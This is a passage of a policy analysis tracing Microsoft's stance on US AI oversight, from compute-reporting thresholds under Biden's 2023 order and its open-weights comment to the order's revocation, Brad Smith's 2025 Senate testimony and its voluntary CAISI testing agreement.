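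The two thresholds fit together. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster exactly at the limit would reach the threshold for a model in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40 per cent of that speed the same cluster would need:

10^6 seconds ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster half that size would take about two months at the same efficiency. Its owner would not have to report it, but whoever trained the model would still have to report the training.

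A company that both trained models and ran data centres could be covered twice, because either activity alone could trigger reporting. If Microsoft acquired a cluster above the limit and rented it to OpenAI for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, Microsoft would have to report the cluster and OpenAI would have to report the training. If Microsoft used the cluster for a training run of that size itself, it would have to report both. If it rented the cluster to a foreign developer, the cloud rule could have required it to report on the customer too.

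The burden would still have been small for companies of this size. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds over time, though it could raise them.

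It is unclear whether Microsoft filed its own comment on the reporting rule. BSA, the Chamber and the eleven associations had objected to the cloud rule more than four months before BIS proposed the reporting rule.

This rule was also still a proposal when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS kept its authority to survey industry under the Defense Production Act because it held that authority through Executive Order 13603 of 2012. A later administration could therefore ask for similar information without a new law.

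### Microsoft's comment on open model weights

Microsoft did send its own detailed comment to another Commerce inquiry that year. The 2023 order had asked for a report on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA, the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications, invited comments until 27 March 2024. Crampton signed Microsoft's response, *Request for Comment (RFC) on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that day.

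Microsoft mostly defended open release. It argued that open models help researchers check each other's work, increase competition and can be used to build safety tools. It wanted voluntary guidance for developers, and it preferred laws against harmful uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, over direct regulation of open-source development.

Microsoft asked the government to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. If any harmful information people could get from a model is already online, publishing its weights may add little danger. But a developer can't take weights back after publishing them or monitor how people use them. Microsoft therefore suggested releasing some models in phases, so that developers could find problems while fewer people had access.

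Microsoft made an exception for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the harm might be so great that it would hardly matter how widely the developer had distributed the model. It wrote that such capabilities could trigger "specific obligations", including export restrictions or a licence for the model or for the computing environment that runs it. These licences match the two it had proposed in May 2023, for models and for data centres. Smith had presented licensing as a central proposal, but by March 2024 Microsoft described it as one possible response to certain dangerous capabilities.

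Microsoft also worried that developers who tried to prevent misuse of their models could face export controls that less careful developers avoided. Under the export rules, software counts as "published", and so is largely free of controls, only if anyone can have it without limits on distribution. Some developers release models under licences that forbid dangerous uses. Microsoft warned that these models might not count as published, while models released with no restrictions on use would. Microsoft had an interest in the issue because it releases models itself, but the problem would affect any developer using such a licence.

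One of Microsoft's technical points is also an argument against the thresholds BIS proposed six months later. Microsoft said that small models, including its own Phi-2, were beginning to outperform much larger ones, and that better training data was reducing the computing power developers needed. As that trend continued, a fixed limit of 10^26 operations would miss a growing number of dangerous models. In 2023, Microsoft had itself recommended using computing power only as a starting point.

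## How Microsoft responded when the order was revoked

President Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. It was number 59 of the 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He introduced the list with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but did not explain his objection to the AI order. His campaign platform had described it as an obstacle to innovation that imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

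Trump gave his reasons three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from ideological bias. He told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify whatever hindered American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, or propose to do so. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

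### What ended and what survived

Developers' duty to report to the government ended at once, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how these confidential exchanges had worked, so outsiders can't easily judge what officials lost. The Commerce Department's two proposed rules were still unfinished. On 17 March, Trump formally reported the revocation to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), citing the emergency-powers law that Biden had used for the order's cloud provisions.

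Much of the order's other work survived because agencies had already finished it. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the Biden administration had reported agencies meeting their goals by the end of 2024, except for a few deadlines in 2025. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." NIST's guidance on generative AI and its report on synthetic content were voluntary, so companies could keep using them without an order. The AI Safety Institute also stayed open.

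The safeguards for the government's own AI lasted until OMB replaced its two memos in April 2025. Trump initially kept another order, which Biden had signed a week before leaving office to speed up the building of data centres. He told reporters it sounded like "something that I would like". Microsoft had therefore lost a fairly light reporting duty but kept the benefit of a policy that could help it build data centres.

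### No public comment

Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia declined to comment on the revocation for the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*. The newspaper wrote that Silicon Valley companies were probably pleased, given their opposition to Biden's guidelines. That reasoning doesn't apply to Microsoft, which had praised the order.

Neither Smith nor Crampton appears to have commented publicly on the revocation in January or February, though a remark in a speech or interview could have drawn little attention. Smith did write on Microsoft's blog about other subjects. He discussed transatlantic investment on 17 February, and on 27 February he warned the Trump administration that keeping Biden's new limits on chip exports would be a "strategic misstep" in the global AI race.

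Smith openly criticised one of Biden's AI policies but not the 2023 order, which is a reason not to read his silence as approval of the revocation. He didn't defend the order either. Microsoft wanted Trump to change the export limits, so it had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with him over an order he had already revoked.

Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale, told reporters that Biden's order was too long but that there were parts of it "that we strongly agree with". He also praised the early signs from Trump's team. Microsoft could have said something similar with little harm to itself.

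### Smith's essay before the inauguration

Smith described his hopes for Trump's second term in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), published 17 days before the revocation. Trump had promised to cancel the 2023 order, so Smith had good reason to expect that it would be revoked. He did not mention the order or NIST in the essay.

Smith asked the government to support technology and infrastructure with more federal money for basic research, particularly through the National Science Foundation. He also wanted a national strategy for teaching people to use AI. Finally, he wanted help with exports, because he feared that China would subsidise its AI in developing countries and win customers who would then find it hard to switch, as Huawei had done with telecommunications equipment.

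These requests fit Microsoft's investments. Smith wrote that the company was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than half of it in the United States. It had also announced more than $35 billion of investment in 14 other countries over three years, which strict limits on chip exports could have slowed.

Smith connected each request to an executive order on AI that Trump had signed in 2019. He wrote that Trump had "rightly focused" on research and on access to federal data, called the emphasis on skills "prescient", and approvingly quoted the order's aim of opening foreign markets to American AI companies. According to Wiley, Trump's first-term orders had also directed NIST to lead the development of technical standards for AI, but Smith did not present NIST's work as a Trump policy worth continuing.

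Smith wrote in the essay that the country "cannot afford to slow its own private sector with heavy-handed regulations", which could be taken as a judgement on Biden's approach. He was probably thinking mainly of limits on chip sales, because in the next sentence he asked instead for a "pragmatic export control policy". But the wording was general, and a reader who knew Trump's opinion of the 2023 order might have assumed that Smith now shared it.

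Smith gave Biden's presidency some credit, asking Trump to build on "the best AI steps" of the previous four years in international diplomacy, including the work of the G7. In October 2023 he had linked the order to the G7's work, but now he mentioned only the diplomacy.

### What Microsoft wanted in the AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, the White House science office asked the public for advice on the AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal research-coordination programme, lists 10,068 responses in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. One stated purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so the request did not encourage proposals for new rules.

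According to a summary of its response seen by Axios (2025), Microsoft asked for investment in AI infrastructure, a stronger electric grid, and faster federal permits for data centres and energy projects. It also wanted training for workers, access to data, better protection against AI fraud, and more attention to the cybersecurity of AI applications. It supported NIST and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared access to computing power and data. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* gave a similar account in April, adding that Microsoft wanted the government to open publicly funded data for AI training and that it supported laws against deepfake fraud.

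Neither outlet reported that Microsoft had asked for licences, a new agency or compulsory reports from developers. Both were summarising a longer document, so they could have left out a minor request. But licensing had been central to Microsoft's programme in 2023, so journalists would probably have noticed if the company had asked Trump for it.

Microsoft's support for NIST came less than two months after Trump ordered his advisers to review agencies' work under the 2023 order, including NIST's. The summaries do not specify whether Microsoft wanted, for example, more money for NIST, the survival of the AI Safety Institute, or only a continued role for NIST in writing standards.

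Anthropic asked the government to build its own capacity to test powerful models for cyber and biological risks. This was closer to Microsoft's 2023 proposals than anything in the summaries of Microsoft's own response. Google and IBM asked for federal law to override state AI laws. The summaries don't attribute either request to Microsoft.

### Smith before the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. His testimony was his clearest public account of what Microsoft now wanted from the federal government.

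Smith (2025) repeated the January programme in more detail in his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*. He asked for predictable timelines for federal permits and a national effort to train half a million electricians over ten years. He didn't ask for licences, a new agency or mandatory reports, and he again left out NIST. He praised Trump's 2019 order and three of his recent ones, on permits, skilled trades and AI education.

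Smith also called OMB's new memos on AI "encouraging". Trump had ordered them to replace the guidance OMB wrote under Biden. Smith liked their emphasis on removing barriers to innovation and on responsible adoption. He had ended his October 2023 statement by looking forward to government use of AI, and this part of his message had hardly changed.

Smith's one detailed complaint was about Biden's rule on chip exports, which capped the number of advanced chips that many countries, including Switzerland, India and Israel, could buy. He wanted Trump to remove the caps but keep the security standards for data centres that housed the chips, so that nobody could divert them to China. In 2023, Microsoft had proposed licensing the data centres that ran the most capable models, in order to control dangerous ones. Smith still accepted government conditions on how companies ran data centres, but their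 purpose was now to keep chips from China.

According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, opened by attacking Biden's order for treating AI as dangerous and preparing the ground for audits and risk assessments. He said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported a milder version of that approach. Smith, who had praised the order, could have taken this as a criticism of Microsoft, but in his opening statement he agreed with Cruz about the need for innovation and faster adoption and did not mention the order.

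Cruz later asked how much harm a "heavy handed prior approval" system like the European Union's would do. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and said the country must be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including at the state level, because they would slow innovation.

This is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's position in 2023, because a licence is a form of prior approval, and Smith had supported a Senate framework that included licensing 20 months earlier. He made no exception for frontier models in his answer, although one could argue that he was rejecting only a broad system, since his earlier plan covered a handful of those models and Cruz had described something heavier. The simplest reading is that Microsoft had stopped asking for licences and Smith was now prepared to speak against them. Altman had moved in the same direction, explaining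 that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

Smith supported some regulation. When Senator Todd Young asked whether other countries would set standards if the United States did not, Smith cited privacy law as an example. Congress never passed a national one, so American companies of any size now tend to follow Europe's at home too. "You must do something," he said, and suggested starting with the lightweight approach that Cruz preferred. He also told Senator Brian Schatz that labels on AI-made images, sound and video would generally help consumers, and recommended C2PA, the provenance standard Microsoft had helped create.

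Smith was more supportive of NIST in person than in writing. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, Altman said no, though NIST could be helpful, and Smith said yes. Smith then clarified that NIST is where standards "go to be adopted", and not necessarily where people first create them. That clarification was consistent with Microsoft's advice of February 2024, which had favoured standards from industry and international bodies.

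Senator John Hickenlooper asked how Microsoft tested its Copilot products. Smith said that most of them started with OpenAI's models, which OpenAI tested first. The two companies then decided through a joint Deployment Safety Board whether a model was safe to deploy. Microsoft also ran its own tests on the finished product, including red teaming, and had its own second board. With the reporting duty gone, no general federal rule required the companies to send the results of such tests to the government.

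### From compulsory reports to voluntary testing

The AI Safety Institute was still operating at the time of the hearing, and Senator Ben Ray Luján thanked Smith and Altman for their companies' involvement in it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name left out "safety", but the centre continued to test advanced models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, while Biden's order was in force. Microsoft announced its own agreement with CAISI on 5 May 2026. Most Copilot products were built on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's agreement already gave the government a way to test some of the most capable models Microsoft sold, which may partly explain the delay.

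Microsoft's agreement is voluntary and covers testing for national security risks. Crampton argued that companies must do this kind of testing with governments. Microsoft had made much the same case to NIST in February 2024 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where the argument is strongest.

The agreement does not replace what ended in January 2025, as a comparison with the old duty makes clear.

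| | Reporting duty under the 2023 order | Microsoft's agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer above the computing threshold | Microsoft, by its own choice |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Voluntary agreement |
| Main source of information | The developer's own reports | Joint testing with the government |
| Main subjects | Training runs, security of model weights, red-team results | National security risks |
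| Power to block a release | None | None |

Officials can learn more about a particular model by testing it than by reading a report, because they don't have to rely entirely on the developer's description. If a company's red team misses a way of using a model to plan a cyberattack, the company's report will omit it, but government specialists might find it. However, the old reporting duty applied even to developers who would rather not cooperate. A company that refuses to sign an agreement can train a very powerful model without telling CAISI, and testing a finished model does not reveal which training runs a developer is planning.

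Voluntary testing also suits Microsoft better than the licensing it once proposed. The company gets access to government expertise and can tell customers it works with federal testers, without needing permission to release a product. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much binding oversight Microsoft would accept in 2026, though Crampton's argument may still be right.

In June 2026, a month after Microsoft announced its agreement, Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models. It is unclear whether Microsoft took a public position on the order.

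Microsoft's support for NIST's work on standards has been steadier. In November 2026 the company pledged to expand its role in developing NIST's standards for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Common standards could help customers compare the safety of agents from different companies. They could also benefit Microsoft. Smith told the Senate that NIST mostly adopts standards written by industry, and if that is right, the companies that do the most work on the standards will have the most influence over their content.
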